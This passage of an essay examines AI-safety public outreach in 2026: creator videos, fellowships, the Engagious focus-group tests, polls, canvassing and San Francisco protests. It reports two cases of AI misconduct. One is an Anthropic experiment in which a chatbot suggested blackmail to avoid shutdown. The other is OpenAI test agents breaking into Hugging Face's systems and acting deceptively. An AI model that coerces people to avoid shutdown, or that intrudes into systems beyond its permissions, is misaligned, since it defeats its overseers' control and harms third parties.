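Both sides could be right, because a short clip may be better for making strangers aware of the problem and a long video better for explaining it. The formula can't settle the argument because the answer is one of its assumptions.

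### Views, understanding and action

Nearly all the published figures measure reach. ControlAI, a British safety organisation, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the danger from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views by April. But a view may last only a few seconds, and people who watched the trailer didn't necessarily watch the film.

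Reach also depends heavily on how a video is presented. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The new title clearly brought in more people, but nobody has measured whether they came away with a more or less accurate idea of the experiment.

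YouTube doesn't show creators what viewers have understood. The Existential Risk Observatory fills part of this gap by surveying people before and after they read an article or watch a video. Its founder says that, on average, 22 per cent changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted. He estimates that the organisation's media work has convinced 1.8 million people in total. The 22 per cent figure is useful because it measures belief instead of attention. The 1.8 million estimate is much weaker, because it rests mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, which he admits may be too high, and because people who buy a newspaper, unlike those surveyed, may not read the article.

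The clearest evidence of viewers taking action comes from Siliconversations, an animated channel. It made a video urging viewers to email their representatives using ControlAI's tool, which it said took 17 seconds. By Trazzi's account, about 80,000 views led to at least 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email, whereas other creators tend to put a link underneath a general explanation.

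Sending an email that takes 17 seconds is a small commitment, and some people may have sent more than one. But the comparison suggests that audience size does not reliably predict how many people will act.

80,000 Hours is still working out what it wants its viewers to do. Its *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents. The charity has no good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently afterwards. The value of that viewing is very uncertain. Staff guess that an hour of it is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the charity's website.

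### Training new creators

The Frame Fellowship, founded by Chen and Akshyae Singh, tries to get more people to make such videos. Singh told Transformer that he could explain the catastrophic threats from AI to his own parents. Before the Frame Fellowship began, Mox, a San Francisco venue, advertised a similar paid fellowship for 20 people, arguing that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

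The first group of 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, met in San Francisco from January to March 2026. For eight weeks, 60 per cent of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society, including automation at work as well as catastrophe. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by one of the founders, they produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits probably account for much of the total. After the programme, 60 per cent of the fellows received funding or contracts from organisations such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

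These results show that the fellowship produces videos and that safety organisations like its graduates, but not what the audiences learned. One lesson the founder draws is to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning more videos and quicker experiments. That is sensible advice for a beginner on YouTube, but it delays finding out whether the videos work.

The fellowship may matter more for the audience it reaches. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT, says about 70 per cent of her audience are women, with many viewers in Britain, East Africa and the African diaspora. She mainly discusses how AI affects work. Her viewers may rarely hear from Berkeley researchers, and may trust her more than they would trust one. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke to the fellows, told them that specialist terms mean nothing to outsiders. When he talks to strangers in bars and airports, he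 says, "I think we might all die", and they ask him to explain.

In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. The main rule, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, was that anyone who failed to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day had to leave. The organisers told the creators they didn't have to mention AI, hoping that people who were free to be silly would build loyal audiences and might later raise the subject sincerely. One organiser said he wanted the programme to get more views per dollar than advertising would.

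The most viewed video was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. Another, with more than 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, which probably made people less worried about AI. One organiser said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The fellows may have heard good arguments for taking the risk seriously, but they may also have been influenced by living rent-free with people who believed those arguments.

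### Who pays, and whether viewers know

Critics call this outreach propaganda. The investor Marc Andreessen said "unaccountable dark money" was behind the bootcamp. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, claimed a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has counted hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a few donors.

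She may be right about the money, but paid videos can't explain where the distrust began. Nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction from AI in YouGov's polls of April 2023, long before the recent push to recruit creators. Before that push, the movement's donors had mostly paid for work aimed at elite institutions. The videos could have spread or sharpened the worry since.

The organisations answer that they are filling a gap in public knowledge. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public is largely unaware of the danger and gets much of its information from creators. Some of the bootcamp's fellows were unbothered by the charge that they were faking a grassroots movement. One told Transformer that it did "fit the technical definition", and another said that artists have always needed money and that audiences still decide whom they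 like.

Creators who accept sponsorship don't always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind *SciShow*, said after the episode ControlAI sponsored that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. This is a mixed result for ControlAI, which paid to reach people who trust Green, because some of them will also hear that he isn't convinced.

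AI's supporters also pay creators. A WIRED investigation republished by the Tech Oversight Project (2026) found that a group called Build American AI had supplied sample lines for influencers, including one that ended "I'm Team USA!!!" The same report says many influencers don't always disclose who funds their work. No federal rule requires people to disclose payment for political support on social media, and only a few states have such rules, according to a Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) article about election campaigns.

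Safety organisations have been fairly open about their spending. The Future of Life Institute says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on digital media, and it has funded 30 projects. ControlAI talks to reporters about its sponsorships. But TikTok viewers don't read application forms, and wouldn't know that a fellowship required most of a creator's videos that month to be about AI unless the creator told them. Naming the funder in the video would take little effort. It might also make some viewers trust the video less. That effect is worth testing, because trust is a large part of what the funders are paying for.

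## The Hugging Face break-in and the 2026 focus groups

Google searches for "AI regulation" rose in 2025 after news of a teenager's death, but there was no comparable event involving loss of control of AI until July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, before either company noticed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

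This was a small loss of control compared with the one in the specialists' argument. The agents did something nobody had wanted, but humanity was in no danger. It still gave campaigners a true story to tell instead of only a prediction, and within a month a research firm had tested it on an audience.

### Two rounds of dial tests

The firm was Engagious, a consultancy that tests and rewrites messages for companies and campaigns. It also holds monthly focus groups of swing voters with the broadcaster NPR, according to its *Swing Voter Project*. On 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August, Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

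In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software plots the group's average setting second by second. Researchers can then see at which sentence the ratings fell, and a moderator asks people why. A survey question at the end might show only that people disliked the script.

The method is useful for editing a speech. It records how people react while they listen, so it is closer to a preference test than to a persuasion experiment. In a small group, one person can also shift the average a lot. If six people have their dials at 50 on a 100-point scale and one turns hers up to 90, the average rises by nearly seven points.

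Engagious thought a script should begin with problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then call for regulation. In July, it argued that catastrophe should be taken seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

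Engagious then rewrote the script. By August more was known about the break-in, so a plain account of it took the place of the three men's warnings. The new script ran in this order:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. **The break-in:** an OpenAI model escaped its controls, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. **Future problems:** people use AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatens humans by itself.
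4. **Rules:** six specific measures for government to take, because the companies aren't taking safety seriously.

Engagious reports that this version worked with men and women of both ideologies, and that the break-in had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had sounded like conjecture or scaremongering to the July groups, but participants in August found it plausible.

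They also began to talk about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, particular episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which trucks and other machines come to life and attack people. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, so Engagious had partly invited these comparisons. They are further evidence that people use films to describe a worry, even when a news story has just caused it.

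### Company leaders as messengers

Engagious tested the three company leaders together, so we can't tell whether conservatives objected to all of them or to one. The result is a little surprising because Musk has many conservative admirers. The simplest explanation is that few people, conservative or not, trust the heads of AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 45 per cent of Americans said they had no trust in them at all, 29 per cent said "not so much", and only 3 per cent said they trusted them a lot.

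Yet people who distrust the leaders don't necessarily dismiss their warnings. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 26 per cent of respondents to Politico's September poll thought the leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. He concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". This overstates the result, because the other 74 per cent must include people who had no opinion and people who thought the leaders sincere but mistaken. But the two polls are compatible. A customer may distrust a bank's managers and still believe them when they say the bank is in trouble, because the managers have no obvious reason to make that up.

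The break-in has the same advantage, since the evidence in August also came partly from an AI company. OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible, which was embarrassing for a company that sells agents. Because the break-in had already happened, listeners didn't have to trust anyone's judgement about the future. This may be why the story persuaded conservatives who had dismissed the forecasts, though Engagious never tested that explanation.

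### What the break-in could show about catastrophe

Participants who found catastrophe more plausible after hearing about the break-in had some reason to, because it is good evidence that AI can act against its makers' wishes in the real world. But the specialists also argue that a future system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and the break-in is much weaker evidence for that.

A sceptic could therefore accept every fact about the break-in and still think extinction very unlikely. Engagious calls the incident "science fiction becoming science reality", but only the milder part of the fiction had happened. Campaigners who rely on the story will need an answer when someone asks how a computer break-in leads to human extinction.

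### How much the tests prove

Engagious changed several things between the two rounds, so the break-in can't take all the credit.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The break-in |
| Complaint about AI in daily life | It makes people dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Science fiction | No acknowledgement reported | The script admits the resemblance |
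| Response to the argument about catastrophe | Fairly convincing to liberals only | Convincing to both sides |

People who used AI had rejected the complaint that it makes people dumber because they didn't think they were getting dumber themselves. The line that replaced it scored much better, especially with liberals. Listeners who have just agreed with one part of a script may be more willing to believe the next. The admission about Hollywood could also have helped by answering an objection before anyone raised it.

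The news had also changed. The first round took place a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In the following weeks, national television covered the break-in, including in the interview in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Most of the August participants said they had missed the story, but they could have picked up a general sense that something had gone wrong with AI.

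Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, but its groups for NPR are small. Two of them in May 2026 had 12 voters in total (Lopez 2026, *Even as anxieties grow under Trump*). If the dial tests used four groups of six in each round, 24 people heard each script. With so few people, if half of those in July found catastrophe plausible, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 28 percentage points between the rounds. The true uncertainty would be larger, because this calculation treats participants as independent and people in a focus group hear one another talk. Dial-test groups can be bigger than six, which would reduce the uncertainty.

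Engagious also doesn't publish the dial readings or explain what it counts as a sizable effect. In Michigan Public's *These swing voters in Nevada say they are not dismissing socialist candidates* (2026), NPR cautions that focus groups are not scientific in the way polls are, but give insight into what voters think and feel. The reactions to the break-in are useful as that kind of insight because they came from people with opposed politics, in their own words, and surprised the researchers, who had not expected the script to need a real example.

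Engagious doesn't name a client either. Since it normally tests messages for clients, someone probably paid for the work, and the aim was evidently to find a persuasive case for "safety guardrails". Readers therefore have reason to check how it treated the other side. Participants also heard a "techno-optimistic" script but believed little of it. The script described AI bringing rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy, solving its own energy problem, and being an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

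Engagious doesn't say who wrote this script, but it doesn't credit an AI company or any other opponent of regulation, so the firm or its client most likely did. A real opponent would probably choose better arguments. In the September poll by CBS News, most people thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, so they may have rejected the script for exaggerating rather than for being wrong. Competition with China, which mattered to most people in that poll, isn't among the weak arguments Engagious lists, although some conservative men raised it themselves, worrying that America would bind itself and nothing would bind China. (Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.)

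Engagious also seems to have tested only one order of topics. No group heard about the break-in first, or heard about future catastrophe without the opening on jobs and children, so the tests can't show that a speaker has to start with present problems.

A randomised trial can separate such effects. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes one by the research group Social Change Lab. In March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100. This doesn't contradict the dial tests, which introduced catastrophe third in the script and measured whether people found it plausible. But the trial took place four months before the break-in. Repeating it with two texts on extinction, only one of which mentions the incident,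 would show whether a real event makes people more willing to act.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

One finding from July doesn't depend on the break-in. Participants supported all six of the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
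- The government would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centres.

People can want several of these measures for other reasons. A farmer who objects to a data centre next door gains from the last one even if he dismisses talk of extinction. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining chips. National polls also find broad support for such measures. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

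This makes it harder to say what the break-in added. If people already favoured the rules, a more frightening script could add little support. It might make people care enough to act, or keep supporting the rules when an opponent talks about cost, but Engagious reports no measure of either. The July result suggests that a campaign for only these six rules could leave out catastrophe, but a campaign to halt superintelligence can't, because the main reason for a halt is the danger that the July groups found implausible.

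How a speaker describes the rules also matters. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures but disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

### Whether the break-in moved national opinion

Most Americans had been wary of AI for years before the events of summer 2026, though many articles connected those events to the high levels of concern that several polls found that September. In the series published by Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent until June 2026, a month before the break-in.

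Fear for jobs was already widespread too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71 per cent worried that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* described a backlash and reported that developers had cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of the year amid local resistance.

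When pollsters repeated earlier questions after the break-in, the answers changed little. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life had not risen since March. The Straits Times reported a small rise in the share who thought AI was bad for society, but that could have been chance.

Other news about AI also makes it hard to isolate the break-in's effect on the September polls. Early that month a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September the New York Times reported Amodei's call for American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, which Musk and Altman endorsed. Politico began polling the next day. Meanwhile, outside researchers were linking OpenAI's agents to further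 incidents, including one on a dormant German wiki and another at RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

A YouGov poll avoids most of this. It ran from 25 to 27 July, less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. Of those with an opinion, 71 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 67 per cent on the same basis in Blue Rose's January figures. A four-point gap between different pollsters means little, and much of the public probably hadn't heard about the break-in yet.

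Two months later, the total was much the same in the AP-NORC poll, but the gap between the parties had widened. Bull (2026) also reports this poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

| Think AI is developing too fast | YouGov, 25–27 July | AP-NORC, 24–28 September |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 63% | 64% |
| Democrats | 68% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 54% |

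The gap between the parties grew from 12 points to 22. In the dial tests, the break-in had persuaded both sides, while warnings from company leaders had persuaded only liberals. If news of the break-in had driven opinion in September, we would expect Republicans to have become more worried too. A change among Democrats alone better fits the leaders' calls for a slowdown and President Trump's opposition to one, which would have pulled Republicans the other way. This pattern is only suggestive, because two pollsters asked the question differently and the figures for each party have wider margins of error than the totals.

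In mid-August, most of Engagious's participants had never heard of the break-in, which is another reason to doubt that the break-in itself changed national opinion. These participants may not have been typical, and no pollster seems to have asked a national sample whether they had heard of it. The closest figure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, in which 69 per cent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Some of them probably overstated what they knew, but the calls for a slowdown had plainly become a big story.

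The break-in could still have mattered indirectly, because it helped prompt calls for a temporary slowdown that reached people who had never heard of Hugging Face. A voter who told a pollster in September that he was worried because even the companies wanted to slow down may have been reacting in part to what OpenAI's agents did in July. If so, the break-in influenced him through the leaders' warnings, and no poll could separate the effects of the two.

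### Opinion in October

The best sign that the break-in affected public opinion comes from an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of various outcomes from the growth of AI.

| Possible result | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
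| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked above job loss, which had topped many earlier lists of worries about AI. Majorities in every party and age group called hacking a high risk. The break-in and the incidents reported after it may have raised concern, but there is no earlier result for comparison, and people feared hackers long before AI agents existed. Some respondents may have been picturing a criminal who uses AI.

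Since 73 per cent of adults called hacking a high risk and 33 per cent said the same of extinction, at least 40 per cent must have said it only of hacking. The August focus groups had found catastrophe plausible after hearing about the break-in, but they had followed a script that connected the two. It is also easier to find catastrophe plausible than to call it a high risk. People who learned about the incidents from the news may have concluded only that AI is good at breaking into computers.

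Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that at the end of October, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked a different question and found a majority against building it without proof of safety. So opposition was widespread before and after the break-in, and we can't tell from these two polls whether the break-in added to it.

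It will be hard to find out how long the effect lasts. Engagious measured reactions within a single session, and people may forget a story within days even if it horrified them. Outside the focus groups, the story kept returning to the news, including when an independent researcher found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as May. If Americans are still worried about rogue agents next year, they may be remembering what they heard in July or reacting to something more recent.

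## Canvassing, protest and the dispute over a broader coalition

In the spring of 2026, a volunteer spent about five shifts canvassing Manhattan voters for Alex Bores, a state assembly member running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Bores wanted stricter rules for AI companies. The volunteer, who belonged to a group of AI safety supporters helping his campaign, described the experience on LessWrong in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*. Unlike the audience at Soares's book talk, these voters hadn't chosen to hear about AI.

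The volunteer told voters that "we could lose control over" AI, and that the companies building it don't know how it works and are in an arms race. The volunteer then presented Bores as a candidate who would hold companies responsible for mass damage. About 90 per cent of voters stayed for the whole conversation. The volunteer had canvassed for roughly 160 hours since 2020 and had never known an issue to hold people's attention so well. Canvassers normally find out what a voter cares about and connect it to the candidate, but these voters were willing to talk about the subject the volunteer raised. In 2025 the volunteer would have expected to hear that AI only predicts words or is a bubble.

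The 90 per cent seems to cover only people who had stopped to look at a leaflet, not those who walked past. The volunteer also reports four to eight "persuasive" conversations an hour. A conversation counted if the voter took a leaflet or left a name and postcode, and the volunteer guessed that the voter had become at least 15 per cent more likely to choose Bores. Nobody checked the guesses. If each shift lasted three hours, the account is based on 60 to 120 such conversations. Other volunteers from the group had similar results, but they had the same reasons to be hopeful. The voters were largely college-educated people in a Democratic primary, so the results can't show how a conversation about AI would go in a poorer or more conservative district.

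### What voters mean by losing control

One reader objected that these voters weren't discussing existential risk. Most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it, the reader argued, and voters control none of these. So a voter who agrees that "we" could lose control of AI may mean that powerful people will misuse it. The reader compared the misunderstanding to that of a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem", meaning that people keep believing in UFOs, and concludes that the astronomers believe in alien spaceships.

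The polls give this objection some support. In April 2026, three times as many Americans were very concerned about a decline in human oversight as about the end of the human race. The volunteer replied that political allies don't need the same beliefs. UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both want better telescopes. Similarly, a voter who fears careless companies and one who fears a hostile superintelligence can both want safety testing. Telling either of them that everyone will die soon would only put them off.

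This approach works only while both voters want the same thing. The volunteer concedes that halting AI development completely would now cause a recession, and that a credible movement for a halt would divide people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction. The approach also means that the 90 per cent figure can't show that voters accepted the specialists' argument. The volunteer could have learned more by asking each voter what losing control of AI would look like and writing down the answer.

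Some people do seem to have the more drastic idea in mind. Another reader found that ordinary people mostly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world like Skynet, though they take the first question more seriously. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a canvasser and two friends questioned 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey, about half by ringing doorbells and the rest mainly in parks. They deliberately chose poorer neighbourhoods and did about ten of the interviews in Spanish. They described superhuman AI as "far smarter than any human at nearly everything", and almost everyone worried that it could become too powerful for people to control.

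Of the 96 people who gave an opinion on whether companies should develop superhuman AI, only two wanted them to do so under current rules or as fast as possible. This is a more useful check on the Bores report than more Manhattan conversations would have been. But the sample is small, and the interviewers approached people in parks who looked open to a chat. The interviewers also introduced the idea of superhuman AI themselves, and some of the people they met had never heard of AI.

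The survey also shows how easily people can misunderstand a phrase they hear. The interviewers asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some people who said they hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they remembered "more powerful AI" and forgot "limits". When the question said "controls" instead, at least one person thought the politicians would be controlling the AI. Canvassers who use these phrases could be misunderstood in the same way, and they have only a few seconds to prevent it.

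### The result of the primary

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With most of the votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent, Bores had 35 and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, had 10, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

Many things besides AI could explain the result. The retiring congressman and the governor both endorsed Lasher, former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, and much of the campaign was about Israel. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts total spending by super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, at $27 million. Some of these groups had links to the AI industry, and Jewish Insider says their spending helped make Bores known as an advocate of regulation. A voter could have chosen Bores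 mainly because she resented the industry's money.

Bores also campaigned on issues beyond the specialists' concerns. Blavity reports that he drew attention to a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His 35 per cent therefore does not measure support for action on existential risk, but it does show that a candidate best known for wanting to rein in AI companies could come close to winning a crowded race in this district.

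A campaign could measure the effect of the conversations themselves by picking apartment buildings at random, discussing loss of control in half of them and another of the candidate's policies in the rest, and surveying residents of both groups of buildings a week later.

### Protests in San Francisco

On Saturday 21 March 2026, protesters walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The organising group, Stop the AI Race, demanded only that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others did. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported dozens of protesters. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, who also makes the TikTok clips about AI risk, claimed nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

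Transformer describes the crowd as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", referring to the chips used to train AI systems. Another called for a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the words OpenAI's board used when it briefly fired Altman in 2023. A passer-by would have needed to follow the industry closely to understand either sign. Some online coverage carried an AI-generated picture of a dense crowd with a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, which was closer to what outsiders would expect of an AI protest.

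Later protests in the city allow a rough comparison. The July figures in the table come from Hunter's *Photos* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* and Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The September figures come from Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) and Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). The October figure comes from KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

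| Date | Reported size | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March | Dozens to nearly 200 | The race to build superhuman AI |
| Saturday 11 July | "Hundreds", over 200, about 400 | Extinction, jobs, rents, the environment |
| Thursday 17 September | About two dozen, "dozens" | Extinction, energy use by data centres |
| Tuesday 20 October | About two dozen | The power of big technology companies, water use by data centres |

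The July march was the largest and seems to have drawn a more mixed crowd. Students, people who work in AI and long-time residents took part, and the signs included "Stop slop" as well as "AI is a weapon of mass destruction". The march took place ten days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the news of rogue agents can't explain the turnout. The protests after that news were much smaller, even though polls in September showed widespread concern. They were held on working days, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

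The October protest had the broadest backing. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions had founded a non-profit, Irreplaceable, in August, and it called a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Its organisers in Boston planned speeches on jobs, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally, where signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". But the crowd there was no bigger than the one that had gathered in September to talk mostly about extinction. National turnout would be a better measure of the protest's reach, but no figure seems to be available.

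### Whether small protests do harm

Before 2026 the crowds were even smaller. An organiser for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said its San Francisco protests consistently drew 25 to 40 people. The organiser gave this figure in a discussion of *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong essay from early 2025. The essay favoured talking to the public but argued that such protests were premature, because people who first hear of the danger from a fringe group may dismiss it for good.

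The author's reasoning depends on a simple model of how protests grow. Some people will protest alone, some will join once they have seen a small crowd, and others need to see a big one. Suppose 30 people will come whatever happens, another 70 will come after seeing a protest of 30, and another 300 after seeing a protest of 100. Three protests in a row would draw 30, 100 and 400 people. But if the 70 need to see a crowd of 40 first, every protest stays at 30, even though 370 other people would be willing to come in the right circumstances. (These numbers are invented.)

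On this model, low turnout is weak evidence of low sympathy. The organiser replied that big protests nearly always grow out of small ones. Another participant recalled German campaigns about internet law and a railway station that were large almost from the start. Others answered that the railway protest had built on decades of environmental organising. The growth from 40 people to several hundred by July 2026 suggests that the early protests had not ruined the cause, at least in San Francisco. It doesn't show that they helped, because ChatGPT's spread, the book and a worsening job market could all have brought people out.

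### The case for joining other campaigns

Alex McCoy thinks the way to draw large crowds is to talk about issues other than extinction. When Transformer interviewed him in spring 2026, he ran the left-wing half of Humans First, a new campaign group. He expected the protests that mattered to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these symptoms of a disease, which was a small set of billionaires gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them, and he thought people worried about extinction were fighting the same disease.

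McCoy's argument is mainly about power. AI companies and their investors can outspend any safety organisation. Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry super PACs, has reported raising more than $75 million. Safety advocates can't match this with arguments alone, so they need allies with leverage over companies or politicians, such as trade unions, customers and voters. McCoy also thinks Congress will pass some law on AI whatever the specialists do, and that the groups that have organised by then will decide what it contains.

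John Sherman, the former television producer, says his main concern is extinction but believes "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father dislikes the new AI rules at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is typing into ChatGPT. Sherman wants people like them, rather than "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language", to raise the subject in their own communities.

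McCoy said that conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco would never bring hundreds of people to a protest. The July march is slight evidence against this, since a group with a single demand about advanced AI drew at least 200 people, though many of them also had other complaints.

Connecting the other complaints to the specialists' argument is harder than Sherman's example suggests. One commenter on the 2025 LessWrong essay described a common experience at work, in which a boss hears that AI makes people more productive, buys some software that doesn't do the job, and raises everyone's targets. Workers in this position are angry about AI and also think much of it is a scam. A campaigner who tells them that AI is becoming powerful very quickly sounds like their boss. The essay suggests asking who would control a superintelligence if anyone could. That question uses people's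 distrust of companies and doesn't require them to believe that the machine would rebel, though they still have to believe that it might work.

Some commenters on Transformer's essay thought the whole approach was confused. One wrote that unemployment is a problem of governing AI, while loss of control means AI acting against the people who oversee it, and that the second doesn't result from the first. That distinction is right, but McCoy could accept it, because he claims that the same people stand in the way of solving both problems.

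### An insular field

Advocates of a broader coalition also criticize the makeup of the AI safety field. In a survey around 2024, 17 prominent experts named insularity and overly theoretical arguments as two of the field's biggest mistakes. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared the AI companies whose founders had warned about AI to oil companies. He said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

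Transformer points out that those already harmed by AI, such as women in faked sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi, are the least represented. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the Frame Fellowship for video creators, asked how people who don't know how he feels could design a solution that benefits him. He also said that the field won't do most things without firm proof that they will work. Nobody can prove that greater diversity would help, because the field has never become more diverse.

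McCoy wants to put those most affected at the centre of the campaign because they will fight hardest. A critic in the comments replied that this makes no sense for extinction, which would affect everyone equally. But McCoy's point is about motivation, and a woman who has found a fake picture of herself online has a more personal reason to spend Saturday at a protest than someone worried about a danger that threatens everybody at some unknown date.

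Other commenters said they had tried to join the field from outside. One said people in its organisations make newcomers feel "crazy or ostracized" for not accepting their pessimism. Another said outsiders take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to meet the same attitude. The complaints are anonymous, but they describe an obstacle that better messages wouldn't remove, since someone persuaded by a video may still give up after the first meeting.

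### Leicht's objections

Leicht makes the most developed case against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He starts by observing that specialists keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around limits on training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, would have been making an outdated demand by the time he wrote. Experts can change their demands quickly, but people who have marched for a demand tend to see a change as a betrayal.

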